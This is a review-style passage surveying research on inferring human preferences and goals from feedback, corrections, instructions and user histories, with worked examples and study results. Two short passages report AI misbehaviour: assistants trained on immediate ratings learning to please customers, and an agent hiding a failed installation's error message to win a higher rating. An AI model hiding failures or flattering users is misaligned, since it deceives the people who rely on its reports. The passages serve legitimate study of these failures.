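If praise measured reward, the same behaviour would always earn the same amount of it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that it doesn't. Whether people praised or criticised an action depended on how the learner had been behaving. They suggest interpreting feedback as a measure of improvement:

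$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Suppose a robot usually lays the table in a way worth 4 to its owner. Today it lays the table in a way worth 6, and the owner praises it. By next month its usual standard has risen to 8, and the owner complains about another attempt worth 6. An observer that treats both reactions as fixed rewards will conclude that the owner's taste has changed, or will average them and learn nothing.

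*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* allows for this by letting criticism stand for the behaviour the person expected. That expectation is hidden too, so the observer needs some idea of what the person thought the robot could do.

People also use praise to teach. Ho and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train simulated learners. The participants used praise mainly to signal what the learner should do, not as a reward for it to maximise. This causes a problem if the learner is a program that does maximise praise. Suppose a trainer gives 2 points for each step towards a door and takes away 1 for each step back. The program can earn 1 point per round trip by stepping forwards and backwards, so it can keep collecting points without ever going through the door. The trainer planned to guide the program to the door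 and then stop giving points.

People who rate the outputs of AI systems do something similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from those answers. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. Their answers were then good evidence of how they wanted the system to behave, but not of how they would behave or what they would choose for themselves.

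### Judging without seeing the result

People often give a rating before they know how their plan will turn out. Suppose a customer who wants to watch films in a certain format asks a shopping assistant for a television with the necessary feature. The assistant says a cheap model has it, and the customer gives the conversation five stars, then discovers at home that the assistant was wrong. The rating measured how well the plan seemed to be going when the customer gave it.

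*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with hindsight simulation, in which a program simulates what the customer does after the conversation and what comes of it, and the rater sees this before giving a score. In their experiments with shopping assistants, systems trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers rather than help them, and hindsight ratings reduced the problem. However, the simulator now has to predict the consequences in place of the rater. If it simulates a customer who wants the television for sport when the real customer doesn't, the rater will see the wrong consequences.

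Other raters never see everything that happened, even afterwards. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an agent that installs software while the user reads only its log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the log shows no errors, the user thinks there is a 90% chance the installation worked. An agent that fails but hides the error message then gets a rating of 0.9, while one that fails openly gets 0. Lang and colleagues show that training on such ratings can reward agents for making their work look better than it is, and can also lead them to waste effort proving that they did well.

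An observer could correct for this if it knew how the user fills in the gaps. It could then treat the 0.9 as evidence of what the user believes about the installation, and still learn that the user wants the software to work. But Lang and colleagues find that even a correct model of the user's beliefs can leave more than one reward function consistent with the ratings.

The observer also lacks information, because it can't see what the user intends. Two users may type the same message after different conversations and want different things. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse an observer that has to infer such hidden states before it learns from comparisons. More comparisons shrink part of the possible error in the learned reward, but they don't remove the part that comes from the observer's inaccurate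 model of the hidden states. These guarantees apply to simplified mathematical models, but they give a reason to doubt that many ratings will compensate for a mistaken view of what users are trying to do.

### Corrections and working together

A correction starts from wherever the robot has ended up. If someone grabs a robot arm that is about to hit a vase and steers it away, they are choosing a path to avoid the collision, which may be nothing like the path they would have chosen from the start. An observer that treats the correction as a demonstration will therefore learn to go near the vase first.

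Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, avoids this by reading a correction as a set of comparisons, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The comparisons come from two sources:

- The corrected path was better than what the robot was about to do. This uses how the person intervened.
- The robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in, so each moment was worse than the one before it. This uses when they intervened.

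Wang tested the first source on whole paths and on matching points along them. The point-by-point version was best at inferring where the object should go, with a mismatch from the right answer of 0.07 (0 would be perfect), compared with 0.16 for timing and 0.70 for whole paths. Timing was better at predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the point-by-point version. An observer that combined the two did about as well on each task as the better source alone, and it worked just as well for people whose corrections it had never seen.

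The assumption about timing is a simple theory of what the person was thinking. Someone may let a robot take an odd route because they expect it to work out, and step in only when it doesn't. Wang also tried a version in which the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to some point and then gets worse, which fits this example better. That version was less accurate on both tasks, so the simpler theory was good enough for short movements of a robot arm. The study didn't use the results to change how the robot behaved, so it doesn't show that people would have to correct the robot less often.

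When people work alongside a robot, they may be too busy to give much feedback, but their own actions can stand in for it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people make pizzas with a robot that passed them ingredients. People could press buttons to judge the robot, and the observer also treated each thing they did themselves as a choice over everything else they could have done at that moment. Its model of the person has two parts:

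$$P(a_H \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[R^{\text{goal}}_H(s,a_H) + \gamma\, R^{\text{pref}}_H(s,a_H)\big]\Big)$$

where $a_H$ is the person's action and $\gamma$ is the weight on preferences, not a discount factor. The first part scores progress on the pizza and the second how well the action suits the person's preferences about working together. If someone adds cheese because the pizza needs it, the first part explains the action, and the observer doesn't have to infer that they like handling cheese. This is a simple way of keeping instrumental steps apart from preferences, but the designer has to know the goal. The formula also scores one action at a time. If someone clears a space now because they will need it in five minutes, the observer will treat this as a preference for a clear table unless the designer has included it in the goal.

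In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback gave better estimates of people's preferences than using one kind alone. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real users, but that evidence is weaker.

### Instructions

An observer can learn from an instruction which action a person wants, and its wording can also show why. Suppose a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive one available. Judging by the flight alone, the traveller may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights. But someone who mainly wanted an expensive flight would probably have described it differently.

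Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model this with a speaker who has two aims. One is to get the right flight today, and the other is to describe their tastes so that the assistant can choose well in future:

$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here $u$ is what the traveller says, $\theta$ is their preferences, $M$ is the set of flights on offer, and $\alpha$ is the weight they give to today's booking. Suppose a JetBlue fan and a lover of expensive flights are equally likely. If they care only about today's booking, each says "the JetBlue flight" half the time, since either description would identify it. If they care only about describing their tastes, the fan says it 90% of the time and the other traveller 10%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the fan says it 70% of the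 time and the other traveller 30%, so an observer who hears it is 70% sure that the traveller is a JetBlue fan, compared with 50% if the observer knew only which flight they wanted.

To test this, Lin and colleagues paired people up in a booking game. One player was given preferences over eight flight features, such as carrier and price, and had to get the other player, the assistant, to book the right flight from three options. Each game had up to six rounds, and players scored more if the assistant could eventually choose without asking. The researchers then measured how often the preferences each observer inferred led to the right flight in new sets of three.

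| Evidence used | Right flight from a new set |
|---|---|
| The flight the person asked for | 52.8% |
| The person's description of their tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight preferences, known exactly | 60.2% |

Wording helped most at the start, because people mentioned what they cared about most. They then tended to repeat themselves, while each new flight gave evidence about all eight features, so the flights became more useful over time. An observer that always knew which kind of evidence to trust would have reached 62.9%, compared with 33% for guessing. This is hard to know because "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" could express a taste for JetBlue or just pick out one flight from the list.

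The researchers tested the observers on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary requests would probably be harder to interpret. The players' preferences also stayed the same during each game, and nobody had a plan for a particular trip. A real traveller might ask for the JetBlue flight because a colleague is on it. Both parts of the model would treat the request as evidence that the traveller likes JetBlue, and the wording would make the mistake worse.

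Pollack's hospital caller was wrong about where Kathy was. A user can also give instructions based on a false belief about what a robot can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the cupboard, take down the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders. If it ignores the instructions and follows only the request, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

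Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot instead works out what the user expected to happen. It runs the instructions through the user's model of the robot, in which it can climb, and looks at the final state. There is a cup of tea, made with good leaves, and a ladder next to the cupboard. The user's full goal $G^*$ must include what they asked for, $G_H$, and must be part of the state they expected, $S_H$:

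$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S_H$$

The robot still has to find out that the leaves matter and the ladder doesn't, so it asks about particular facts. A general question such as "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because people forget to mention what they take for granted, such as that tea should be made with water. Once the robot knows the goal, it can reach the good leaves in some other way.

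A plan that the robot can't carry out may still show what the user wants. But to use this method, the robot has to know what the user believes about it, and users' beliefs about AI systems vary and quickly go out of date.

### Assuming a teacher who isn't there

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why assuming that people are teaching can backfire, even if they often do teach. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a "literal" person, who just wants to get there, is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants the robot to learn, always walks on the grass.

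Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes 67% sure. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. The first robot is less sure than it should be if the person was teaching, but its belief has still moved in the right direction. If the person was just walking, the second robot is certain without good evidence, and no later evidence can change its belief.

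Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write $U(H,R)$ for that payoff, with L for literal and T for teaching:

$$U(T,T) \ge U(T,L) \ge U(L,L) \ge U(L,T)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because, with a literal robot, a person who is trying to teach does at least as well as one who isn't. So the worst result for a literal robot, $U(L,L)$, is at least as good as the worst result for a robot that assumes a teacher, $U(L,T)$. The proof compares only these worst cases. The robot that assumes a teacher could still do better on average if most people teach and recognising this helps a lot.

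In one experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or take away points. Some people were only trying to score points, while others knew that another person would learn from their moves. The teachers often visited several safe colours and went round in loops to show that the tiles were harmless. One robot assumed that people were teaching, and a literal robot assumed that they were only trying to score points. As expected, the first robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. But even with people who were teaching, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though this difference was not significant.

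One reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it as the model expects. Only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching it fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified, which the literal robot also handled better.

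Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers didn't help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Their example has two possible preferences and nine observed actions. The actions are four times as probable under one model as under the other, but the joint probability of the true preferences is 12.5% under that model and 14.8% under the less accurate one.

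The less accurate model does better in this example because two mistakes cancel out. The observer assumes that both preferences are equally common, but six of the nine actions come from people with the second. The less accurate model overestimates how often those people take an ambiguous action, which happens to bring the observer closer to the right answer. With the right prior, the observer would do better with the more accurate model. A designer who improves an observer's model of behaviour therefore needs to check the preferences it infers as well as the actions it predicts, because the improvement may expose a mistake elsewhere.

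## How well do current assistants infer what a user is trying to do?

Assistants built on language models can now draw on a long conversation, months of a user's history or a record of their screen. This evidence is messier than the planning problems Gusmão and colleagues gave language models, because those problems included a list of candidate goals. In studies from 2025 and 2026, assistants did fairly well with explicit requests and much worse when the user's goal was vague or changing.

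### Deciding when to consult past records

A reader who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison with related terms or the history of the idea. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, trained small language models to tell such intentions apart. Their system sits between the user and the main assistant. It has a library of the same user's past actions, each with a label for what the user wanted and a short explanation. For each new action, IntPro can do one of two things:

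- It can name the intention straight away.
- It can write some guesses at the intention, search the library for records with similar explanations, and then decide.

Either way, it produces a label and an explanation for the main assistant. The explanation includes the quoted action, its purpose and the clue that supports that reading.

IntPro first learns from worked examples and then from rewards. During the second stage, it makes eight attempts at each case. If $\alpha$ is the share of attempts that were right, each attempt earns the following, on top of a point for a correct answer:

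| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | $\alpha$ | $-(1-\alpha)$ |
| Searches the records first | $1-\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ |

On average, searching increases the reward if it raises accuracy by more than $\alpha - 0.5$, where $\alpha$ is the share of attempts that are right. When seven of eight attempts are right, searching would have to raise accuracy by more than 37.5 percentage points, which is hardly possible. When only two are right, searching increases the reward even if it lowers accuracy by up to 25 points. The reward therefore pushes the model towards searching past records in hard cases, whether or not they help.

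The choice still worked well in tests. The table shows accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Version | Highlighted text | Dialogue | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the search reward | 47.8% | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| IntPro, never searching | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| IntPro, always searching | 45.4% | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| IntPro, searching at random but equally often | 48.3% | 67.2% | 76.3% |
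| IntPro, choosing when to search | 51.4% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Best possible choice each time | 57.5% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

IntPro searched past records in 12% of the highlighting cases, 20% of the dialogue cases and 45% of the social media cases. These records can help or mislead the model. Four earlier instances of praise helped it correctly conclude that a speaker who said "You are really good" was not being sarcastic. But when another speaker advised someone to "just do nothing", a history full of denials led the model to misread the advice as opposition.

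The search query also affected accuracy. When Gemini 3 Flash classified the social media posts, its accuracy was 47% without past records, 60% when it searched them using the post itself, and 64% when it searched them using a guess at the intention.

IntPro beat Gemini 3 Flash on all three datasets, but it had trained on labels from those datasets. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, also beat Gemini on the highlighting task, by 45% to 40%. Much of IntPro's lead over Gemini may therefore come from learning how annotators used the labels. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether IntPro's conclusions improved the main assistant's answers.

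### Predicting a purchase from a vague search

In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify what real shoppers went on to buy. They collected 5,648 sessions from a platform that combines videos with shopping. Each shopper began with a vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), made it more specific, and bought something within half an hour. The model saw one of the searches and had to pick the purchase from about 14 products the shopper had looked at. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

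| Model | Vague search, no history | Vague search, with history | Specific search, no history | Specific search, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |

Adding a shopper's history raised the language models' accuracy on vague searches by less than 2 points, but it raised the accuracy of UniSAR, a recommendation program trained on past searches and purchases, by 12 points. The newer GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2, scoring 25.4% on vague searches when given the history. The models usually identified the kind of product the shopper wanted. GPT-5.2 picked the purchased product 96% of the time when the alternatives were drawn at random from the whole dataset, but it did poorly at picking which of several similar products the shopper would prefer.

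Some of that difficulty is unavoidable. On a sample of 100 vague searches, people picked the item the shopper bought 34% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 25% of the time. The sample is too small to be sure that people are better, but it shows that they are usually wrong too.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the histories contained information specific to each shopper. Shuffling the histories lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 24.2% to 21.9% and Qwen3's from 22.7% to 20.5%, roughly what each scored with no history. In another test, models compared the purchase with one rejected product at a time. GPT-5.2 chose the purchase 71% of the time with no history, 68% with a "counterfactual" history taken from a different shopper, and 83% with the shopper's own history. Since another shopper's history didn't help, the improvement must come from information about this shopper, not from having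 more text or from memorised links between searches and products.

The matched history helped much more in these pairs than in the full list. A purchase that beats 71% of 13 alternatives ranks about fifth on average, and one that beats 83% ranks about third. History can therefore move the right product up the list without often putting it first.

Inferring the shopper's aim as a separate step helped a little. When GPT-4.1 used the shopper's history to rewrite the vague search before each model chose a product, accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 points across eight models. But a purchase is a single choice that may reflect what was in stock or what the platform displayed first, and it doesn't show whether the shopper wanted the shirt for a party or for work.

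### Acting on what a history implies

Suppose a user who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth removed and asks an assistant to order dinner. The assistant should order something soft tonight without concluding that the user no longer likes spicy food. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBA-Bench, a benchmark of 6,962 tasks like this. IBA stands for "implicit behavioral alignment", which means acting on needs that the user's history implies but the request leaves out.

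GPT-5.1 generated the benchmark from 400 invented personas, and about one exchange in every hundred is relevant. Each task has hidden requirements, and language models judge how many of them the assistant's response meets. GPT-5.1 itself met 69% of the requirements, and DeepSeek-V3.2 met 67%. DeepSeek's score rose to 79% when it had to search the history from several angles and work out what the evidence implied for the task, and to 82% when it could also choose which of these steps to run.

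Models did better when asked about a user's preferences than when they had to act on them. In one case, a user had switched from three meals a day to four, but DeepSeek still planned three, even with the extra steps. So an assistant can infer a preference correctly and still fail to use it. IBA-Bench scores only the response to the current task, so an assistant that orders the soft dinner could score well even if it wrongly records a lasting preference for soft food.

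### Long-term goals from screen activity

*Behavior Latticing*, by Zhao and colleagues, inferred motives from people's screens. An earlier system, in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), turned screenshots into statements about a user's preferences, context and intentions, each with a level of confidence. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) went further and tried to infer long-term goals. Its system, Tempo, observed 14 people's computers for a week and grouped its observations into actions, actions into activities, and activities into goals. It also used each person's answers to twelve questions about their roles, stresses and priorities.

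Participants rated 80% of the goals as accurate (at least 1 on a scale from −3 to 3). But the figure was still 79% when the questionnaire was removed, and 79% when the hierarchy was removed too. The hierarchy made more difference to whether the whole set of goals reflected what mattered to the person, and not just what they happened to do. Of the two versions without the questionnaire, the one with the hierarchy had an average rating of 0.79 for this, and the other had 0.07.

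The questionnaire made individual goals fit people's priorities better, but it led to confident mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". More screenshots might not fix this kind of error, because someone who compares rents and schools in another city may be looking for a stable home for a growing family or trying to leave a place where they no longer belong.

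The ratings are also a lenient test, because people may accept a flattering or general description of themselves. The results would be more convincing if participants had written down their goals beforehand, or if the inferred goals had predicted what they did the following month.

### Goals that emerge during a conversation

Users often reveal what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studied this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces, so the goal never changed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studied conversations in which the goal can change. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant in New York and then adds that they are vegan, changes the location to Brooklyn, or moves on to booking a table. The researchers took a problem with a known answer, made it the user's final request, and invented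 earlier turns that led up to it, so that they could still use the original answer for scoring.

After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 80% to 71% on database queries. Moving to a new task generally reduced accuracy the most. When GPT-5.1 had to state the user's current goal after each turn, it was right 98% of the time with two added details but only 82% of the time with two changes of task.

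Misunderstanding the goal explains only part of the drop. When the task changed during database-query conversations, giving GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the goal at every turn raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored on single requests. The earlier conversation apparently still distracted it.

By the final turn, these users have said everything the model needs, but real users may not yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts out wanting a poem about an animal and only later realises that it should be about a pet, and then a cat. The user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has suggested one or written about one. In a study with 75 real people, models trained on such simulated users satisfied participants more and took less time than the alternatives.

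A user's goal may also stop making sense. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one simulated user wants a simple Excel stock tracker but keeps adding features until it has become a large software project, then asks for a timetable to finish it within a couple of months. The assistant should say that this is unrealistic. Nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of 490 such scenarios, and they did worst when a request had outgrown its limits or an earlier decision needed revisiting.

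The studies differ in what they count as a correct inference:

| Study | What it scored | Source of the right answer | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A goal from a fixed list | Annotated labels | Real readers and social media users, and scripted characters |
| Yang and colleagues | The next choice | The purchase | Real |
| Song and colleagues | Requirements met in one task | Invented personas, with language models as judges | Simulated |
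| Sapkota and colleagues | Long-term goals | Participants' own ratings | Real |
| Tack and colleagues | The final answer and, in one test, the current goal | Existing benchmarks and the script | Simulated |
| Kim and colleagues | Goals discovered and met | Goals a language model derived from finished work | Simulated, with a separate study of real people |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the final response suited the situation | Scenarios written with a language model | Simulated |

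None of these scores measures whether the assistant recovered the user's whole plan. Tempo comes closest, because it links actions to goals, but its accuracy ratings covered only the goals.

### Why simulated users may be easier to read

When a language model writes a user's plan and then the behaviour that follows from it, the clues in that behaviour come from the plan. A real person's behaviour also reflects habits, interruptions and other plans. Language models also tend to write typical behaviour, which is easy for another language model trained on similar text to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer had a similar advantage when its test paths came from the same model of planning it assumed.

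Suppose a user has one of two equally likely plans, and each clue they give points to the right plan 90% of the time if the user is simulated but only 60% of the time if the user is real. After three independent clues that all point to the same plan, an observer should be 99.9% sure of the simulated user's plan but only 77% sure of the real user's. An assistant tuned on simulated users might be 99.9% sure in both cases.

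Researchers sometimes deliberately remove ambiguity from their tests. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated traveller hints at wanting a direct flight by mentioning a tightly packed schedule. The researchers checked that each hint clearly implied the intended preference, but a real traveller with a packed schedule might care more about the departure time. Chen and colleagues found that a language model left free to play the user could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, so they used fixed rules to decide what the user does next. These rules make the test fairer, but they also make the simulated user more orderly than many people are.

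Language models may also share assumptions about what makes a user believable. When Song and colleagues checked 200 of their tasks for plausibility, coherence and fit with the persona, human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, while AI annotators did so 94% of the time. This suggests that people saw more room for doubt, though it doesn't show which group was right.

Simulated users can be harder to read in other ways. IBA-Bench buries its clues in irrelevant conversation, and most of Tack and colleagues' users follow a script even when the assistant has misunderstood them. Kim and colleagues' results with real people suggest that training on simulated users can be useful. Researchers could measure how much easier simulated users are to read than real people by giving both groups the same goals and comparing how often an assistant identifies each group's goals correctly, but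 none of these studies did so.

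## Does modelling the plan make learned preferences more accurate?

A good test would give two observers the same behaviour and the same list of possible preferences, let only one of them model the plan, and compare what each infers with preferences the experimenter already knows. Few studies do all of this, and those that do use simulated people. In those simulations, modelling the plan makes the inferred preferences much more accurate if the model matches how the simulated people plan. Studies of real people usually measure something easier to check than a preference, such as the person's next choice, and the gains are smaller.

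### Choosing among routines

Someone crossing a city will probably choose between walking and taking a taxi, because they have done both before. They may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. If they take a taxi, an observer that assumes they considered every option might conclude that they like riding in taxis.

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan try to avoid this mistake by modelling a plan as a series of options. An option is a routine of several actions that a person chooses as a single unit, such as "drive to work". It specifies the states in which the person can start it, what they do in each state, and how likely they are to stop there. A single action counts as an option that stops after one step. The person chooses between options by the Boltzmann-rational rule, where an option's value is the total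 reward they can expect from starting it now and then continuing to choose by the same rule.

The observer sees only the actions. Three moves north could be three separate decisions or part of one routine, so the observer considers every series of options that could have produced the actions and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \sum_i P(\text{actions} \mid \text{series } i) \prod_k P(o_{ik} \mid s_{ik}, \theta)$$

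where $\theta$ is the person's reward function, $o_{ik}$ is the $k$th option in series $i$, and $s_{ik}$ is the state in which the person chose it. To list the series, the program goes through the observed states in order. At each state it finds every option that could have taken the person along the observed path to some later state, and adds that option to every series that reaches the current state.

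Suppose a taxi driver makes four moves along the road past their workplace, although another road is shorter. If they like that road, they make each move with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.2. An observer who ignores routines multiplies the probabilities of the four moves, getting 0.0625 if the driver likes the road and 0.0016 if they don't, so the trip raises the odds that the driver likes the road by a factor of 39. Now suppose the driver also has a routine for driving to work that covers all four moves, and chooses it with probability 0.3 if they like the road and 0.2 if they don't. If the observer includes this routine and, for simplicity, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the totals become 0.3625 and 0.2016, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.8.

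Cundy and Filan tested the method in the "taxi world", a standard grid of 25 cells with four landmarks. The driver collects a passenger at one landmark and takes them to another. Each move costs 1, a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger costs 10, and a delivery earns 20. In this version, up to five cells cost nothing to enter, like roads the driver enjoys, and the observer has to work out which ones. There are about 68,000 possible sets of free cells. (The paper gives 6.7 million reward functions, apparently because it counts the same cells in different orders separately.)

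The simulated driver had two routines, each leading to a cell next to a landmark, so it made small detours that had nothing to do with enjoying the road. An observer whose model included these routines continued to assign high probability to the true reward function as it saw more trips. With the routines left out of the model, that probability fell as the number of trips grew.

In a harder test, the observer had to infer the routines, given only that the driver had up to three, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, this observer assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the observer that didn't model routines assigned it less than 0.03.

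This comparison isolates the plan model well, because both observers saw the same trips, considered the same reward functions and knew the correct $\beta$. But the simulated driver planned exactly as the better observer assumed, so the experiment measures how much accuracy an observer loses by ignoring routines if people use them. It doesn't measure how often people use routines, or how well the method works when their routines are less tidy than the simulated driver's.

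### The Wikipedia game

Cundy and Filan took their data on real behaviour from Wikispeedia, a game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to identify the target article. Each routine was to go to one of the articles that appeared most often in a separate set of training games, such as "United States" or "Europe".

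The model fitted those training games best with about 150 routines. In the fitted model, players were fairly consistent when carrying out a routine ($\beta$ of 3.0) and much less consistent when choosing what to do next ($\beta$ of 0.4). These values seem reasonable for people who know one or two hundred topics well and have to guess at the rest.

The observer chose between the true target and a random article the same number of links away, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding routines raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. A simple program that compares the topics of articles did about as well. A program that West and Leskovec built in 2012 with hand-crafted features, most of them based on the articles' text, did better, so knowing what the articles were about helped more than knowing about routines.

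The observer also predicted a goal that the game had assigned to the player, so a correct prediction revealed nothing about the player's preferences. The result is evidence that real people plan in routines, which the taxi experiment had to assume. But no one has shown with real people that modelling those routines helps an observer learn their preferences more accurately.

### Why the method doesn't scale

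The number of possible series of options grows exponentially with the number of places that routines can lead to. If there are $m$ such places, and each can be reached from $n$ others, there can be $n^m$ series to consider. When $n$ is 10, five places give 100,000 series and ten places give 10 billion.

The number of possible routines is a bigger problem when the observer doesn't know which ones a person has. A routine in the taxi world could assign any of six actions to each of 500 states, so there are $6^{500}$ possible routines, and a driver might have any combination of them. Cundy and Filan avoided this by allowing at most three routines and 16 destinations, which leaves about 700 combinations. For the Wikipedia game, they chose the routines themselves because their method couldn't have inferred 150 of them.

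The program could save time by discarding unlikely series early, but that would require a model of human behaviour reliable enough to identify them, and an imperfect model was the original problem. Cundy and Filan suggest that very good models of people might help by supplying strong priors over what people are likely to do. Language models can now supply such priors, as they do in Gelpí and colleagues' system, so the obstacle may be smaller than it was in 2018.

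### People who give in to temptation

People can depart from the best possible plan by following routines, and also by making plans and then abandoning them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. Someone who discounts this way can prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, then change their mind on day 30 and take the 100 dollars.

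Suppose a doughnut is worth 9 when Alice eats it and −6 one step later, while a vegetarian meal is worth 2 at first and 6 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps away, the vegetarian café is two steps beyond it, and $k$ is 1. From where Alice starts, the doughnut is worth $9/4 - 6/5$, or 1.05, and the meal is worth $2/6 + 6/7$, or 1.19, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth $9 - 6/2$, or 6, and the meal is worth 2.17, so she goes in. An observer that looks only at where she ate will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, though without discounting the doughnut is worth 3 to her and the meal 8.

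A "naive" planner like Alice doesn't foresee the temptation. A "sophisticated" one does, and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs, discount rate and type of planning together. Given a person who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to eat at the café once, the model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as a random mistake.

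The person was invented, so no one knew the right answer. Evans and colleagues instead compared the observer with 50 people who saw the same three trips. Of these people, 54% said the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the 54% is the share of people who gave that answer, while the observer's figure is how sure a single observer was.

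The other experiments give better evidence about how people explain behaviour. When 120 participants knew the person was well informed and usually ate at the café, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation of both routes. Without this background, other participants more often suggested that the person hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, or had wrongly thought a noodle shop was open. The observer's three most likely explanations were the same as these participants'. It ranked false beliefs above temptation because temptation explains the routes only if the doughnut and the meal are worth nearly the same to the person.

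### People who misunderstand the controls

False beliefs are easier to test when the experimenter creates them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who are wrong about how their own actions work, such as a driver who skids because they don't know how ice affects steering. Their actions look foolish but would make sense if the world worked the way they imagine.

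The method has two stages. The observer first watches the person do tasks whose goals it already knows, and works out what beliefs about the controls would make sense of their actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one the observer could explain everything by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal.

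In a simulated grid world, a standard observer that assumed the person's beliefs were correct failed to learn their reward function from behaviour based on mistaken beliefs. The same algorithm succeeded when it was given beliefs already inferred from situations where the person's goals were known. A third observer, which tried to learn the beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. This is evidence against a simple version of joint inference.

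Like the taxi experiment, this one changes little except the model of the person, although the observer with that model also needed the extra tasks. The simulated people again behaved as the method assumed.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

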